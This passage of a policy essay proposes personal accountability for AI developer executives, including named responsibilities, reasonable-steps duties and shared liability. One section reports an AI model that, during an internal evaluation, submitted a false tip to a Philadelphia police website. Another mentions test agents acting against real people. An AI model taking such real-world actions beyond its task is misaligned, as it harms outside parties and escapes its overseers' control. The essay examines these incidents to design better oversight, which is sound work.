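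Separating the executive who creates a risk from the one who monitors it is a good idea, and none of the American laws requires it. But the penalties still fall on the company, and an executive who ignored a warning would pay nothing unless the company chose to punish them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times New York's highest fine for a single violation.

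### A senior-manager regime for AI developers

A personal accountability regime could start with the roles in the EU code and define them specifically enough that two executives couldn't each claim the other was responsible. One possible list has five functions.

| Function | What the holder answers for | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The decision to release a model, and the safeguards it has on that day | Chief executive |
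| Evaluations | Whether the tests are thorough and the reported results accurate | Head of safety |
| Security | Protecting model weights from outside thieves and from staff | Head of security |
| Internal use | What models may do inside the company, including during training and tests, and who monitors them | Head of research |
| Incidents | Investigating failures, and telling regulators and anyone affected | Chief risk officer |

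The chief executive should be responsible for release decisions and unable to delegate that responsibility. A head of safety can recommend a delay but usually can't impose one on a company that is racing a rival, so it would be unfair to hold that person accountable for the release. Internal use should be a separate responsibility because a model can do damage long before any release decision. Each responsible person would sign a statement of responsibilities, and the company would have to show how the five sets of responsibilities fit together.

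In British banking, a regulator approves senior managers before they start. This rule is hard to copy in the United States, where the president's control over regulators could turn approval into a White House veto over whom a company hires. Few people have a long record of managing frontier AI risks, so a regulator would also have little to judge a candidate by. A better version would let the company appoint whom it likes and give the regulator 30 days to object on published grounds, such as past dishonesty, with a right of appeal.

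New York could run a modest version of senior-manager rules through the office that will administer the RAISE Act. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity rule already requires a bank's top executive and security chief to sign a yearly statement on whether the bank complies. The new office is allowed to consider extra reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, so it might be able to ask developers for a map of responsibilities. Fining or banning individuals would almost certainly need another law.

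### Reasonable steps while good practice is unsettled

Regulators would find it harder to judge whether a manager took reasonable steps at an AI company than at a bank, where they have decades of experience. AI developers don't agree on how many attempts to give a model in a hacking test, let alone on when to stop a release.

Managers could be judged against the developer's own safety framework, which the state laws already make binding, but executives would then have a personal reason to keep the framework vague. Managers could instead be compared with their peers at other companies, but all the companies may be careless. A US court faced this problem in 1932, when it held the owner of two tugboats liable after they towed barges into a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other tug owners supplied them either. The court decided that a whole industry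 can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

It would be fairer to judge managers by what they did with the information available at the time. Suppose a head of evaluations reports that a model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks, below the 25% that triggers strict safeguards. The logs show that the score was still rising when the computing budget ran out, and an outside tester gets 40% a month after release. Reporting the 20% score might have been an honest mistake in 2023. In March 2026, AISI published evidence that success rates keep rising with the computing budget. A manager who saw the same logs after that should at least have asked for a longer run or told the chief executive that the score was unreliable.

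A regulator could make the duty more predictable by publishing a short list of minimum steps for each function and revising it every year. A manager who followed the list would have a defence, unless they knew of a danger it didn't cover. The list would be incomplete, and some managers would do only what was on it. But without it, good candidates may turn down the jobs because they can't tell what would get them fined.

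At British banks, a senior manager already answers for the AI systems used in their area, whether the bank built or bought them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers. That month the FCA also opened the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, into how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and how regulators may need to adapt.

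A bank manager can test a purchased model, restrict its use and keep a person in charge of the biggest decisions, but can't see how it was trained or what the developer's private tests found. Carlos Abarca's fine over TSB's failed computer migration shows the danger of relying on a supplier's written assurance, and a bank that buys a frontier model may have little else to rely on. If somebody at the developer were personally responsible for the accuracy of its test results, the bank's manager would have more reason to trust them.

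### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

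Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police objected to the delay. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

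None of the three state laws would have required a report, because the tip injured nobody and was far from a catastrophe. A small model may also fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. A duty of responsibility like Britain's wouldn't have helped either, because it applies only after the company has broken a rule. Personal accountability therefore requires ordinary rules for the company to follow. For example, the law could prohibit a developer from letting a model submit anything to an outsider's system during a test without permission, and require the developer to promptly tell anyone affected if it happens.

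The head of research, as the manager responsible for internal use, would then answer for letting the model submit forms on live websites. The company could easily have made the web pages read-only, blocked form submissions, or used copies of the sites. In the manager's defence, the worst known incidents of this kind became public only later, when Anthropic reported cybersecurity incidents from its evaluations on 30 July and AISI disclosed in August that its test agents had acted against real people. But a model that performs tasks on random pages will eventually reach a form with real consequences, and a careful manager could have foreseen that without a precedent.

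After 30 July the manager had a clear warning and should have ordered a search of the logs for similar cases. Responsibility for the 81 days depends on when the company found the tip. If a reviewer noticed it in August and nobody called the police until October, the chief risk officer would have to explain the wait. If the search found it only a few days before 7 October, the head of research would have to say whether the search started promptly and had enough staff. Whoever trained the model would be harder to blame, because no developer knows how to train this behaviour out reliably.

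A sensible regulator probably wouldn't fine anyone for this, because the harm was small and the company disclosed the case, changed its training and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The regulator would more likely set a deadline for better controls and make a named manager responsible for meeting it. If the same thing happened again the next year, that manager would find it much harder to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

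### Objections to naming managers

A British ban is a serious threat because a bank can't operate without a licence or put a banned person in a senior post. AI developers need no licence, which might make a similar ban hard to enforce, but existing laws offer some alternatives. British courts can already disqualify a person from running any company for up to 15 years, and American courts can bar people from leading listed companies. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A legislature could require the statement to name the responsible managers and have regulators reject any statement that lists a banned person. It would also have to raise the current penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a statement.

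Harm from AI can be hard to trace. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, investigators may never establish whether the model gave them decisive help, or whether a longer test would have revealed the danger. This is a good reason not to punish managers for outcomes, but a weaker objection to holding them responsible for their conduct. A regulator can check whether a manager read a warning, asked for more tests or misreported a score, even if the cause of the attack is never established. The PRA's case against Abarca depended mostly on what he had asked SABIS and told the board.

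Some of the managers will be abroad. American regulators can't easily fine a research director in Hangzhou, and British regulators would struggle to fine an executive in San Francisco. The EU already makes foreign developers appoint a representative inside the bloc, but a representative with no power over the model can do little more than pass on messages. As a condition of selling a service in its country, a government could require the company to have a local executive with the authority to suspend it there. This would work for a company with local customers, but not for an open-weight model, which people can download wherever its developer is based.

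The head of safety is the obvious person to blame in a company that wants to protect its chief executive. That would be perverse, because the people who worry most about the risks would be the most likely to be blamed. Giving the release function to the chief executive removes part of the problem. The rules should also protect a manager who recorded an objection and told the regulator about it. Even so, a regulator with a small budget will be tempted to pursue whoever signed the most documents.

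The most serious objection to personal accountability is that it could discourage candour. Anthropic published its October report voluntarily, and a manager who expected a fine for the contents might have argued for a shorter report or none. Staff might also stop writing down their doubts. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating prompt disclosure leniently and concealment harshly. British regulators did something close to that with Jes Staley. They only fined him for trying to unmask a whistleblower, but the FCA banned him for misleading it. Leniency would have to be a written rule, though, because a manager deciding whether to report a failure can't rely on a regulator's goodwill.

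### Prison, strict liability and shared liability

Criminal law threatens executives with prison, the penalty they fear most, but convictions are hard to obtain. Britain's offence of causing a bank to fail has apparently never been used, which suggests how hard. American law makes conviction easier for some offences. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had left the problem to subordinates, but prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent it and failed to. He was fined $250. Convicting executives without proving that they knew of the problem may be tolerable when the penalty is that small, but not when it is years in prison.

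In AI, criminal law is probably best used against lying. To prove that an executive knowingly signed a false test result or hid an incident, a prosecutor doesn't have to settle any scientific dispute about what the model could do. Under US law, chief executives can already go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable testing, and the company has a reason to find precautions that a regulator hasn't thought of. Victims also get compensation, which a fine on a manager doesn't provide. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected cost is $1 billion.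 It would refuse to spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage.

As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, and the company would pay them before a catastrophe left it unable to. But courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and some dangerous models may cause a catastrophe without a smaller accident first.

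Developers could also share liability, as the operators of American nuclear reactors do. Each operator insures its own plant, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A pool of AI developers could pay for a bigger disaster than any one of them could alone, and could compensate victims when an attacker had used several companies' models. Members would also want to know how carefully their rivals tested, since they would share the cost of an accident.

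However, splitting all damages equally would weaken each company's incentive to prevent them. Suppose one of six developers runs a 1% risk of causing $6 billion in damage, and a $20 million safeguard would remove that risk. If the developer is liable alone, the safeguard saves it an expected $60 million. If all six split the bill equally, it saves only $10 million, so it won't buy the safeguard. A pool should therefore start paying only after the responsible company has paid a large first share. If the developer pays the first $3 billion and a sixth of the rest, its expected saving is $35 million, and the safeguard is worth buying again.

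Company liability can leave executives untouched, as happened at banks. An executive who earns a large bonus from an early release may have left by the time a court awards damages. Rules that hold managers personally accountable address that problem but can't compensate anyone, since no manager could pay for a disaster. The two fit together fairly well, with the company liable for the damage and named managers answerable for how they made the decisions. Regulators could also copy Australia's rule on deferred bonuses. In AI companies much of that pay is in shares, so losing it could hurt executives far more than a British fine.
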